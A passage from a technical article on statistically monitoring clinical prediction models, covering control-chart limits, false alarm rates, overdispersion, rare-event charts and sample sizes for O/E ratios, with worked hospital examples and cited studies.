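The chart's five signals need not reflect five episodes of unusually good care. The unit's overall SMR was 0.78, so an average block had 7.8 deaths on a chart centred on 10. Sigma would be about 2.6 deaths if all 30 patients had the same risk, and it is smaller with the mixture of risks in a real unit. The average block therefore started at least 0.9 sigma below the centre line, and a further chance drop of about one sigma would take it across the two-sigma limit.

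The researchers then recalibrated the model, using logistic regression to fit its predictions to their own patients' outcomes, and redrew the charts. They found no evidence of change during the 18 months. The five low blocks came from a steady gap between the model's predictions and the unit's outcomes, plus chance.

The redrawn charts give convincing evidence about change within the period, but they can't show whether the whole period was unusual, because the recalibration used the same 589 patients. This forces total predicted deaths to match total observed deaths. It would also have hidden part of any real change. A hospital can avoid both problems by recalibrating on one period and charting the next.

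A hospital should check its baseline over a long period before drawing any limits. If the invented hospital's O/E ratio is steadily 1.15, a typical month has 23 deaths against 20 expected, and nobody would notice a z of 0.8. Over a year there are 276 deaths against 240 expected, with a sigma of 13.5, and z is 2.7. If the hospital then corrects the predicted probabilities, later flags will be much easier to interpret because the old error will no longer be mixed with any new change.

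Cockings and colleagues acknowledged that the p chart has weaknesses. It has little power to detect small changes, it tests each block without using evidence from earlier blocks, and staff must wait for a block to finish before they can test it. The researchers chose the chart because clinicians and managers could understand it, and they used it alongside a running total of expected minus observed deaths.

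### Limits from the points' own variation

An analyst can also ignore the predicted variance and estimate sigma from how much the monthly results have varied. The standard method uses an individuals chart, which plots each month's value, and a moving-range chart, which plots the absolute difference between consecutive months' values. The limits on the individuals chart are the mean plus and minus 2.66 times the average moving range. Advantive's *Formulas and Tables* lists the factor 2.66, which is 3 divided by 1.128, because two successive values from a stable normal process differ by 1.128 sigma on average.

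Over six months, the invented hospital has 20, 24, 18, 22, 17 and 21 deaths, with 20 expected each month. The O/E ratios are 1.00, 1.20, 0.90, 1.10, 0.85 and 1.05, with a mean of 1.02. The moving ranges are 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.23. The limits are 1.02 ± 2.66 × 0.23, or 0.40 and 1.63. These are close to the limits of 0.42 and 1.58 calculated from the predictions.

An individuals chart can detect a month that differs from the others, but it cannot detect an error that was present throughout. If each of the six months had ten more deaths, the moving ranges would stay the same and the limits would move up to 0.90 and 2.13. No month would fall outside them, even though deaths would be running at one and a half times the predicted number. The z statistic would flag two of the months, those with 32 and 34 deaths.

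The first stretch of data therefore needs care. NCSS's *Individuals and Moving Range Charts* describes the usual procedure, which sets the limits from the mean and standard deviation of an initial series of observations, during which the process should be in control. If the model was already failing then, the limits will be based on its failing performance.

The method works for statistics such as the AUC, whose variance is harder to calculate than that of a death count. It also allows for ordinary differences between months that p(1 − p) leaves out.

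### A quiet year in Amsterdam

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) applies individuals and moving-range charts to a model that predicts whether a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive. The model is meant to spare low-risk emergency patients an unnecessary test. It ran silently at Amsterdam UMC from October 2021 to September 2022 and made predictions for 3,035 visits, of which 13.4% had a positive culture.

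Each month, the researchers charted the AUC, the Brier score and the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a model identifies patients who have the event. None of these measures was flagged in any of the twelve months, although the pandemic was changing both patients and practice, and the proportion of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its own control limits. The researchers concluded that the model was robust to a changing environment and didn't need recalibration.

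The model's monthly ranking of patients nevertheless varied from rather poor to very good, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.86 and an average of 0.78. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.02, but this cannot describe the twelve monthly values, because twelve values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.038. The 0.02 may be the standard error of the average.

Chance could easily explain the whole range of monthly AUCs. An average month had about 253 visits and 34 positive cultures, and by a standard approximation an AUC of 0.78 from a sample of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The highest and lowest of twelve such values would typically differ by 0.16, so the swings are not evidence against the model. But with this much random variation, three-sigma limits would be near 0.63 and 0.93, and very few problems with the model's ranking would push a monthly AUC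 outside them.

If the model's true AUC had dropped from 0.78 to 0.70 halfway through the year, limits fixed in advance around 0.78 would have had about a 40% chance of producing at least one flag in the remaining six months. If the analyst had instead centred the limits on the average of all twelve points, that average would have fallen to 0.74, and the chance of a flag at any time in the year would have been only about 15%. The chart would then most likely have shown no flags even with this serious loss of discrimination.

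The Brier score is weaker evidence of good calibration than the researchers suggest. They use it instead of checking calibration directly and take its stable average of 0.10 as a sign that the model was well calibrated. But a badly calibrated model can have a good Brier score, as the halved risks in the invented hospital showed, and a model that gave every patient a 13.4% risk would score 0.116, only slightly worse. A monthly O/E ratio would have been more informative, particularly because cultures were positive more often than in the data used to build the model (13.4% against 11.5%).

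Schinkel and colleagues acknowledge that one year is short. A stable model is perhaps the most likely explanation for their results, but the lack of flags is weak evidence for it.

The z statistic has the same problem at the invented hospital. If every patient's risk rises by a quarter, there is still a 46% chance that a whole year passes without a flag, despite about 60 more deaths than the model predicted.

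In a large national dataset, there were real differences in mortality between intensive care units within the limits. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) examined 877 yearly SMRs from 88 Dutch units over eleven years. Only 12 were outside the 99.8% limits, which are roughly three sigma and which the registry had widened to allow for extra variation between units. Another 194 were between those limits and the 95% limits.

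The researchers then looked only at the 671 results inside the 95% limits. Mortality still differed between units by more than chance would explain. For two similar patients in two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically about 13% higher in the worse unit. Some units had a high SMR year after year without crossing the wider limits in any year. The researchers say that imperfect adjustment for patients' illnesses may explain part of this, but testing each year separately would not have flagged these units for investigation.

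They recommend reading each year's result together with those of earlier years. If the invented hospital had 25 deaths in each of twelve months, it would have 300 deaths for the year against 240 expected. The z would be no more than 1.3 in any month, but 4.5 for the year.

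## How often the rule raises a false alarm

Under a normal curve, each point on a three-sigma chart has a 0.27% chance of raising a false alarm. A hospital that checks one chart every month therefore has a 1 − 0.9973^12 = 3.2% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a 15% chance over five years. With two-sigma limits, the chance is 4.6% per point and 43% per year.

The invented hospital, with limits of 8 and 32 deaths, has a slightly higher chance of a false alarm, 0.33% each month, because the distribution of death counts is skewed. The skew has a larger effect when events are rare.

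### A hundred charts

A hospital that runs 20 models and follows each in five age groups has 100 charts and plots 1,200 points a year. It should expect 1,200 × 0.0027 = 3.2 false alarms a year at three sigma, and about 55 at two sigma. These averages hold even if the charts are correlated, but then the false alarms come in clusters, for example when a bad winter affects several models at once.

The analyst could widen every limit until all 100 charts together had only a 0.27% chance of a false alarm each month. This would take limits of about 4.2 sigma, and the invented hospital's chart would flag a month only if it had at least 37 deaths. If every patient's risk rose by a quarter, the average wait for a flag would grow from 16 months to about 20 years. Investigating three false alarms a year takes perhaps two weeks of an analyst's time, so widening the limits looks like a very bad choice.

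For hospitals with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues point to the less drastic option of controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. Such methods typically require stronger evidence for a lone flag than for one of a dozen in the same month.

### What run rules add

Many hospitals also look for patterns inside the limits. The best-known set of rules comes from Western Electric, and flags a chart when any of these happens on one side of the centre line:

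- one point lies beyond three sigma
- two of the last three points lie beyond two sigma
- four of the last five points lie beyond one sigma
- eight points in a row fall on that side

Each extra rule adds another chance of a false alarm. NIST's *What are Variables Control Charts?*, part of an engineering handbook from the American standards institute, reports that the full set raises a false alarm about once every 92 points, compared with once every 371 for the three-sigma rule alone. The hospital with 100 charts would get 13 false alarms a year instead of three. NIST notes that some users keep the extra rules but put less effort into following up their signals.

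Run rules are good at detecting modest shifts that last. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an appendix to an online book on control charts in healthcare, gives results for two rules that flag unusually long runs on one side of the centre line and unusually few crossings of it. Half of the 2,000 simulated charts, each with 24 points, had a shift of two standard deviations midway. The rules flagged 885 of the 1,000 shifted charts and 73 of the 1,000 stable ones. Three-sigma limits alone would flag about 63 in 1,000 stable 24-point charts, so a hospital that plotted monthly points and used both methods would flag roughly 13% of its stable models every two years.

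The run rules were therefore 12 times as likely to flag a shifted chart as a stable one. But the share of flags that are false also depends on how often models go wrong, which few hospitals know. If only one model in ten shifts like this within two years, 1,000 models would produce about 89 true flags and 66 false alarms.

### Limits from a short baseline

All these rates assume that the analyst knows the true centre line and sigma. In practice, analysts often estimate one or both from past data and keep the estimates for a long time, sometimes for several charts. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) argues that a chart's performance with those particular estimates matters more than its average performance over all the baseline samples the analyst might have drawn, because a chart based on an unlucky sample can perform worse than that average.

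If the hypothetical hospital centres its chart on the average of a three-month silent trial, the standard error of that average is 0.58 sigma. A centre line that is off by one standard error gives a false alarm rate of 0.79%, or one month in 127. With a full year of baseline data, a centre line off by one standard error gives a false alarm in one month in 259.

Errors in sigma cause bigger problems. An analyst who estimates sigma from the moving ranges of twelve monthly points can easily get a value 20% too low or too high. If the estimate is 20% too low, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 61 months. If it is 20% too high, false alarms drop to about one in 3,100 months, but the chart will miss real faults.

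The 2011 paper's remedy is the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the baseline data to see how much the estimates could have varied. The analyst then adjusts the limits so that the false alarm rate is acceptable with high probability, despite chance variation in the baseline. A simpler remedy is to collect more baseline data. NIST quotes Shewhart's rule of thumb of at least 25 samples of four, and Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, warn that limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points, which take about two years to collect on a monthly chart. A new model needs monitoring sooner than that, which is a good reason to start with a sigma calculated from the predictions.

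More data does not help if neighbouring months resemble each other, as they do when an influenza outbreak spans January and February, because the moving ranges are then too small. With a correlation of 0.3 between one month and the next, the limits on an individuals chart are about 2.5 true standard deviations from the centre, and 1.2% of points fall outside them.

False alarms can also occur when the number of patients varies from month to month. Anhøj and colleagues charted a monthly average of long-term blood glucose among children at a diabetes clinic. On an ordinary individuals chart, April 2020 was above the upper limit. Far fewer children than usual attended that month, the first of Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown, so the average was more subject to chance variation. When the researchers let the limits vary with the number of patients, the point fell inside them. The z statistic from the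 predictions adjusts for the number of patients automatically.

### Real variation in large hospitals

Suppose a hospital network uses a model to predict a complication, and 40,000 patients a month each have a 1% risk. The network expects 400 events a month with a standard deviation of 20, so the three-sigma limits are 340 and 460. Suppose also that the true rate averages 1% but varies between months with a standard deviation of 5% of its average, because of weather, infections, staffing and other things the model leaves out. This variation adds a second standard deviation of 20 events, which brings the total to √(20² + 20²) = 28.3. The limits are then 60/28.3 = 2.12 standard deviations from the centre, and about 3.4% of points fall outside them, nearly 13 times the nominal rate of 0.27%.

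Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. The effect of the same 5% varies greatly with hospital size, as the table shows for patients with low individual risks.

| Expected events a month | Total variance ÷ predicted variance | Points outside three sigma | Average time between flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.34% | 24 years |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.73% | 11 years |
| 400 | 2 | 3.4% | 2½ years |
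| 1,600 | 5 | 18% | 6 months |

At a small hospital, ordinary differences between months are small compared with the chance variation in patients' outcomes. At a very large hospital, that chance variation almost averages out, so the limits are close enough to the centre line for the ordinary differences to cross them, causing false alarms.

It is debatable whether these flags are false alarms, because the rate did change in those months. But if the rate has always varied by 5% and no doctor would act on a change of that size, nothing relevant has changed, and the investigation will probably find nothing to fix.

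Seasonal variation also causes false alarms, but more predictably. If events in the network run 10% above the predictions every winter, a winter month averages 440 events and has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding the threshold of 460. Over three winter months, the chance of at least one flag is about 40%. Because the analyst knows the cause, they can adjust the expected number for the season.

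### Widening the limits

When the causes are unknown, analysts usually estimate the extra variation and widen the limits to match. One way is to square the z value of every baseline month, average the squares, and multiply sigma by the square root of that average. The average should be about 1 if chance in individual outcomes explains all the variation, but in the network it is about 2. Multiplying sigma by √2 moves the limits to 315 and 485 and returns the false alarm rate to 0.27%.

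Analysts often apply this correction to funnel plots, which compare many hospitals over one period using limits that narrow as the expected number of events grows. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* describes national audit data from 41 hospitals with an overdispersion factor of 4.39. The correction reduced the number of outliers from several to two, one worse than expected and one better.

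An alternative is to add a separate variance for real differences between hospitals or months, which statisticians call a random effects model. *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, by Mohammed and Laney, reports that the statistician David Spiegelhalter compared several remedies and on balance favoured this one. The choice matters when periods differ in size. For a month with 100 expected events, multiplying sigma by √2 gives limits of ±42%, while adding variation between months with a standard deviation of 5% gives ±34%. The narrower limits are more sensible because most of the scatter in a small month is due to chance, which the unadjusted sigma already covers.

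Laney's chart bases the correction on the changes between consecutive months. The analyst calculates z for each month, divides the average moving range of the z values by 1.128, and multiplies the three-sigma limits by the result. Suppose the network has 392, 427, 387, 414, 378 and 400 events in six months (a short baseline, for simplicity). The changes average 32 events, or 1.6 sigma, so the multiplier is 1.6/1.128 = 1.42 and a month is now flagged only if its z is beyond about 4.3. For the invented hospital's six months in the previous section, the multiplier is 1.05, so the limits barely change. Mohammed and Laney see this as a reason to use the chart routinely, since it seems to do no harm where there is no overdispersion.

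If neighbouring months are positively correlated, however, the multiplier can drop below 1, which narrows the limits when they should be widened. It is better to treat 1 as the minimum.

The corrections also delay the detection of real changes. After a lasting 10% rise in events, the network would wait about 14 months on average for a flag with the widened limits, compared with about 4 months with the original limits.

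A worse problem is that the extra variation may be the fault that monitoring is meant to detect. Suppose one laboratory in the network fails to send results in some months, and the model underestimates risk in those months. If the analyst includes these swings in the baseline and treats them as overdispersion, the limits will be wide enough to contain them. Mohammed and Laney caution against adjusting data without investigating why it varies. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* (2011) calls statistical correction a last resort, to try only after adding the missing patient characteristics to the model.

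Data from the Dutch intensive care registry suggest that wide limits can miss almost all the variation between units. When Termorshuizen and colleagues included every yearly result, the odds of death for similar patients typically differed by 21% between two randomly chosen units. When they removed the few results outside the widened 99.8% limits, the difference was still 20%.

For a prediction model, it is better to look for the cause first, correct the expected numbers where possible, and widen the limits only for any remaining variation. Plotting the original limits faintly behind the widened ones also helps staff see how much variation they have agreed to tolerate.

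### False alarms against delay

Every choice so far has traded false alarms against delay. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) measured both on synthetic data in *KAISEN*. As a measure of fairness, they monitored the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and patients with Medicaid (American public insurance for people on low incomes) or no insurance. They used a CUSUM chart, which adds up successive deviations from the baseline and raises a flag when the sum crosses a limit. Each point covered a window of 1,200 patients.

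The researchers simulated 16 diseases with three random seeds each, for 48 runs of 40 windows each, and widened the gap from window 20. They set the limit at 4, 6 or 8 times the standard deviation of the eight baseline windows. These multiples apply to a running sum, so they are not comparable with the three-sigma limit on an ordinary chart.

| Limit | False alarms | Average run length without change | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected |
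|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | 59 | 10 windows | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows |
| 6 sigma | 27 | 21 windows | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows |
| 8 sigma | 11 | 52 windows | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows |

The strictest limit cut false alarms by four-fifths, but a faulty model scored about 1,700 more patients on average before the chart flagged the problem. The true increase is a little higher, because the average leaves out shifts that the chart never detected.

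At 6 sigma, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. The seed with most of the misses had the noisiest baseline, so its limits were highest where the shift was hardest to see. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one group of patients does not transfer to another, and they recommend no default limit.

With only three seeds and a baseline of only eight windows, much of the apparent difference between populations may be due to chance error in estimating the limits. That would also explain why the 27 false alarms came from only five runs. Whether the difference is real or due to chance, limits that a hospital copies from elsewhere are unreliable.

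*Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data. Patients' risk scores considerably affected the number of false alarms, with fewer when average risk was higher. Outside medicine, *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested DDM, an automatic drift detector, on simulated data. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of runs in which nothing had changed, and no setting Oda tried eliminated the false alarms.

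### Stating the error rates in advance

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests instead of improvising. Before looking at the data, the hospital would state the null hypothesis, for example that performance has not dropped. It would also state the chance of a false alarm (a Type I error, rejecting the hypothesis when it is true) and of a missed change (a Type II error, keeping it when it is false). They prefer this to letting a model update itself continuously, partly because a regulator can audit a fixed model and a written test more easily.

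The best argument for their proposal is that hospitals rarely calculate the second error rate, the chance of missing a real change. If every patient's risk rises by a quarter, the hypothetical hospital's monthly test has a 94% chance of missing the increase. Stating that figure in the monitoring plan would make clear that a month without an alarm is little reassurance. Researchers planning a clinical trial commonly accept a 20% chance of missing the effect they care about. To match that with a three-sigma threshold, the hospital would have to pool about nine months of data.

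A statistically significant change may not be clinically important. For tests of performance, Dolin and colleagues address this by building a margin of tolerable loss into the null hypothesis. If the network similarly decides to tolerate a 10% rise in events, it flags the model only above about 503 events (440 plus three sigma). The 5% wobble would then cause a flag about once in 7,000 months, while the network would flag a lasting 25% rise after about two months on average. This seems better than estimating a wider sigma from the baseline, because an unstable baseline cannot enlarge a margin that doctors fixed in advance.

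The tests for changes in the data have no margin for trivial differences. Their null hypothesis is that the distribution of patients is exactly the same as before, which is never quite true. If ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, a difference of half a year in average age between two months of 40,000 patients each is almost four standard errors. In the proposed sequence, a significant change in the data leads to a test of performance, so a trivial shift results only in an unnecessary second test. The greater danger is at a small hospital, where the first test may miss an important shift and performance is then not tested at all. A hospital that already has its outcomes should test performance every time, even when the first test finds no change.

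The stated error rates also depend on assumptions. Dolin and colleagues assume that patients within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, and they leave dependence over time to future work. The network does not meet that assumption, and its nominal error rate of 0.27% is really 3.4%. Repeating a test every month also raises the error rate, unless the test is designed to remain valid when repeated.

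A hospital can check its false alarm rate without waiting decades to count false alarms, by averaging the squared z values over 24 months. If the model and sigma are correct, the average should be about 1, with a standard error of 0.29. An average of 2, as in the network, would be strong evidence that the real false alarm rate is far above the stated one.

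## Monitoring outcomes that are rare

In a large network, chance variation almost averages out, so three-sigma limits flag even trivial differences. When events are rare, chance variation is large relative to the number of events, and a hospital can miss a model whose risks are wrong by half. Suppose the invented hospital's short-stay ward takes 50 low-risk patients a month, each with a predicted risk of death of 1%. The expected number of deaths is then 0.5 a month, or six a year.

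### Where three-sigma limits break down

With 0.5 expected deaths, sigma is about √0.5 = 0.71 and the upper limit is 0.5 + 3 × 0.71 = 2.6, so the hospital flags the model at three deaths. The Poisson distribution shows how often that happens by chance. It gives the probability of k events when E are expected, and it is accurate when every patient's risk is small:

P(k) = e^(−E) × E^k / k!

The probabilities of zero, one and two deaths on the ward in a month are 60.7%, 30.3% and 7.6%, so the probability of three or more is 1.4%. A normal curve has only 0.135% of its area above the upper limit, so false alarms are about ten times as common as they would be if the counts were normally distributed. The ward would have a false alarm every six years instead of every 62.

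Longer periods reduce the error but don't remove it. Over four months the ward expects 2 deaths and the upper limit is 6.2, so the hospital flags the model if there are seven or more. The chance of that is 0.45%, still more than three times the nominal rate.

The chart's lower limit, E − 3√E, is above zero only if E is more than 9. With fewer expected deaths, no count can fall below it. If the ward's true risk were a tenth of the predicted risk, the ward would have a death only every 20 months, and neither a monthly nor a four-monthly chart would ever flag the model. A limit just above zero is hardly better. With 10 expected deaths, only a period with no deaths falls below the limit, and if the model predicted twice the true risk, about one period in 148 would have no deaths.

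Benneyan (2008), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, gives rules of thumb for how many patients each period should include. At a risk of 1%, a period needs 500 patients (five expected events) for the distribution to be reasonably symmetrical, and 892 for the lower limit to be above zero. The ward would need ten months to admit 500 patients and 18 months to admit 892. Benneyan calls it an "ironic dilemma" that better processes need more data. The five-event rule is rather lenient for three-sigma limits, because with five expected deaths the true chance of crossing the upper limit is 0.55%, four times the nominal rate.

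### How large an error the chart can detect

Suppose the ward's true risk doubles, so that an average of four deaths occur every four months instead of two. Each four-month period then has an 11% chance of seven or more deaths, the number that triggers a flag, so the first flag comes after an average of nine periods, or three years. About 36 patients die in that time, compared with 18 at the original risk.

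A short calculation gives the number of expected deaths needed to detect a smaller error. If the true rate is 20% above the predicted one, the count averages 1.2E. The hospital has an even chance of flagging the model when that average lies on the upper limit:

1.2E = E + 3√E, so 0.2√E = 3 and E = 15² = 225.

For any proportional excess d, the answer is E = 9/d². The table also gives the larger number needed for an 80% chance.

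| True excess of deaths | Expected deaths for a 50% chance of a flag | Expected deaths for an 80% chance | Years for the ward to reach a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 36 | 65 | 6 |
| 20% | 225 | 385 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,500 | 150 |

The whole hospital expects 20 deaths a month, so it needs eight or nine months for an even chance of detecting a 20% excess. By then it expects about 170 deaths, which is fewer than the Poisson formula would require, because high-risk patients add less variance than the formula assumes. For the ward, no choice of limits makes a 20% error detectable within a useful time.

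### Exact limits

An analyst can at least correct the false alarm rate by calculating the probability of every possible count. Before any patient is added, the probability of zero deaths is 1. Each patient with risk p then changes the probabilities as follows:

new P(k) = old P(k) × (1 − p) + old P(k − 1) × p.

Here is the calculation for three patients with risks of 1%, 10% and 45%.

| Patient added | No deaths | 1 death | 2 deaths | 3 deaths |
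|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk | 0.990 | 0.010 | | |
| 10% risk | 0.891 | 0.108 | 0.001 | |
| 45% risk | 0.490 | 0.460 | 0.049 | 0.0005 |

Once the analyst has included every patient in the period, the result is the Poisson-binomial distribution of the number of events. The analyst then finds the lowest count for which the probability of that many events or more is at most 0.135%.

For low-risk patients, the Poisson formula gives almost the same limits as the exact calculation with less work, but it works poorly when individual risks are high. The hypothetical hospital expects nine deaths a month among its 20 patients who each have a 45% risk of death. Poisson limits would flag the model only if all 20 died, while the exact limits would flag it at 17 deaths.

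Counts are whole numbers, so even exact limits cannot give exactly the false alarm rate the hospital wants. On the ward, the chance of four or more deaths in a month is 0.18% and the chance of five or more is 0.02%, so no limit gives a rate between those two. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, point out that an analyst can choose the limit whose false alarm rate is just below, just above or nearest to the intended rate, provided they decide which in advance.

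They also found that a method commonly called "exact" is wrong for setting control limits. It calculates a confidence interval, which is the range of true rates consistent with an observed count, but control limits should show the range of counts consistent with a known rate. With one expected death, the lower end of the "exact" 99.8% interval is just above zero, so any hospital with no deaths falls below it. This would flag 37% of hospitals performing as expected, instead of the intended 0.1%. Analysts should therefore check how a software package calculates limits labelled "exact".

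Properly calculated limits can also flag overprediction a little sooner. A period with no deaths is unlikely enough to flag once 6.6 deaths are expected, whereas the three-sigma formula requires more than 9.

Exact limits take longer than three-sigma limits to flag a model that underpredicts. With two expected deaths, the exact limit is eight instead of seven. If the true risk doubled, the ward would wait an average of 6.5 years for a flag, compared with three years under three-sigma limits. Three-sigma limits appear more powerful at low counts partly because they produce more false alarms.

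### Longer periods

Testing after more deaths have accumulated makes better use of the evidence. The table, which counts only flags for too many deaths, shows this for the ward.

| Period | Expected deaths | Flag at | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.5 | 3 | 6 years | 1 year |
| One month | 0.5 | 4 | 48 years | 4.4 years |
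| Four months | 2 | 7 | 74 years | 3.0 years |
| One year | 6 | 14 | 275 years | 3.1 years |

The four-monthly chart gives fewer false alarms than a monthly chart that flags at four deaths, and it detects a real rise sooner. In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) found that, for events with a 1% rate, enlarging each period from 30 patients to 200 raised the average number of patients between false alarms 17-fold, from 840 to 14,400. The number needed to detect a rise to 3% only quadrupled, from 150 to 600.

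The disadvantage is a delay in detecting a sudden, large rise in risk. If the ward's risk rose tenfold in January, a monthly chart would probably flag it with January's results, while a yearly chart could not flag it until December's results were in. Some services treat too few patients for the method. Neuburger and colleagues note that a typical English hospital operates on 25 to 30 patients a year for cancer of the oesophagus or stomach. At that rate, it would take about seven years to collect one period of 200 patients.

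To avoid such delays, Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a CUSUM chart, which the analyst can update after each patient.

### Counting patients between deaths

Another option is to end each period when a death occurs. A g chart plots the number of patients between one event and the next, and a t chart plots the time between them. Benneyan suggests the g chart particularly for event rates below 1%.

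To adjust for risk, the analyst adds up the predicted risks of successive patients until one dies, then starts again from zero. If the model is right, the sum averages about one expected death. Larger sums suggest that the model predicts too many deaths, and smaller sums that it predicts too few. Adding up risks is better than counting the days between deaths, because closing a ward for two weeks adds days even though its patients' risks are unchanged.

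The g chart can detect when deaths are rarer than predicted, which the ordinary chart cannot. At a 1% risk of death, the probability that 660 patients in a row survive is 0.99^660, or about 0.13%, so the hospital can flag the model after a run of that length. The ward admits 660 patients in just over 13 months. If the true risk were a tenth of the predicted risk, the flag would come after about 19 months on average.

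The same chart cannot detect a rise in deaths. The shortest possible gap occurs when the next patient dies. At a 1% risk, the chance of this is 1%, which is far above the intended false alarm rate, so even the shortest gap cannot count as a signal. Neuburger and colleagues also found that their g chart could not detect increases. It detected a fall from 1% to 0.5% after 2,400 patients on average, a change that the ordinary chart could not detect.

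The remedy is to wait for several deaths before each decision. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes a version of the t chart that does this with the time to a chosen number of events, and Albers (2011), in *Risk-Adjusted Control Charts for Health Care Monitoring*, develops a version that adjusts for patients' risks. It works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as one per 200 deaths.
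2. Choose how many deaths to wait for, such as three. Each group of three may then cause a false alarm with a probability of 3/200, or 1.5%.
3. Find the expected number of deaths at which the Poisson probability of three or more is 1.5%. It is 0.509.
4. Add up patients' predicted risks until the third death. Flag the model if the sum is 0.509 or less, and otherwise start again from zero.

In Albers's example, patients have an average risk of death of 0.1%, so the third death is expected after about 3,000 patients. The unadjusted chart flags the model if that death comes within the first 509 patients. Suppose it comes at patient 498, but 15% of the patients so far were in the severe group instead of the usual 10%. Their predicted risks add up to 0.62, and the adjusted chart does not flag the model because early deaths are less surprising when patients are sicker.

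On the ward, one false alarm per 200 deaths means one every 33 years. After the risk doubles, the flag comes after 36 deaths on average, or three years. By the same formula, deciding after every death would take about 100 deaths to raise the flag, and deciding after every fifth death would take about 22. Waiting for more deaths before each decision therefore detects modest errors sooner, but it delays the response to a sudden large one.

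These limits are sensitive to small errors in the estimated baseline rate. Albers cites earlier research in which a 10% error raised the false alarm rate by 30% to 90%. The ward would need many years of its own data to detect an error of that size.

### How many patients an O/E ratio needs

A hospital may want to know how wrong the model is, as well as whether to flag it. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give a formula for the precision of the O/E ratio. If φ is the proportion of patients who have the event and O is the number of events, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

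SE = √((1 − φ) / O).

Since O = Nφ, the number of patients needed for a chosen standard error is

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²).

Their worked example is a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which happens to 1.8% of patients. They accept a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.62 for the ratio of observed to predicted events when the true ratio is 1, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.245 on the log scale. This requires 0.982 / (0.018 × 0.245²), or 909 patients, of whom about 16 would have a valve failure. Estimating the calibration slope precisely would require 9,835 patients.

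Riley and colleagues argue that even the upper end of the interval, which looks very wide, means a risk of 2.9% instead of 1.8%, a difference of about one patient in 100. That may be tolerable when the model only helps doctors counsel patients, but it is less so if a treatment threshold lies between the two figures.

A narrower interval, from about 0.9 to 1.1, requires a standard error of 0.051. The next table gives examples from Riley and colleagues and from *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, which includes a plan for validating a future model for ovarian cancer surgery.

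| Proportion with the event | Patients needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 193 |
| 20% | 1,538 | 308 |
| 10% | 3,461 | 346 |
| 2% | 18,839 | 377 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the number of events needed only doubles, while the number of patients needed rises almost fiftyfold. At the ward's 1% risk, the hospital would need about 38,000 patients, or 63 years of admissions.

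Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, say that the minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events is only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the setting. For data that already exist, they suggest calculating the precision that the sample size allows. If the ward has the expected six deaths in a year, the standard error is 0.41 and the interval around the ratio of 1.00 runs from 0.45 to 2.22. The hospital could report that interval beside the ratio so that nobody takes a ratio of 1.00 as proof that the model is accurate.

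### Pooling hospitals and using a commoner outcome

Hospitals that use the same model can pool their observed deaths and their expected deaths. Ten wards like the invented one would have a combined 60 expected deaths a year, so they would reach 225 in under four years, compared with 37.5 years for one ward. Pooling works well for detecting a fault that affects every hospital, such as a bad software update.

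Pooling delays the detection of a local fault. If the risk doubles on only one of the ten wards, the pooled O/E ratio rises by 10%. The pooled chart would have an even chance of flagging that rise after 900 expected deaths, or 15 years, while a chart of the affected ward alone would have an even chance after 18 months. A network should therefore chart both the pooled total and each hospital separately, and accept the extra false alarms.

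Monitoring a more common outcome gives results sooner without involving other hospitals. In the ovarian cancer example, estimating the O/E ratio for death requires 18,839 patients. Estimating it for severe complications, which affect 20% of patients, requires 1,538, and estimating it for any complication, which affects half of them, requires 385.

Monitoring a more common outcome in place of a rare one requires a model that gives a separate probability for the more common outcome, and accuracy for one outcome doesn't guarantee accuracy for the other. Suppose 20% of patients have a severe complication, a tenth of those patients die, and no other patients die. If staffing problems double the death rate among patients with the complication, total mortality rises from 2% to 4%, but the O/E ratio for complications stays at 1.00. Monitoring the more common outcome is most useful for detecting faults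 that affect both predictions, such as missing laboratory results.

### Bayesian estimates

The O/E ratio can be misleading when there are very few deaths. A year without a death on the ward gives a ratio of 0, even though its patients had some risk of dying. A Bayesian estimate combines the year's data with a prior distribution, which describes how far from 1 the true ratio is likely to be.

A convenient choice is a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s. Its effect is the same as adding 1/s² deaths to both the observed and the expected totals:

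estimated ratio = (O + 1/s²) / (E + 1/s²).

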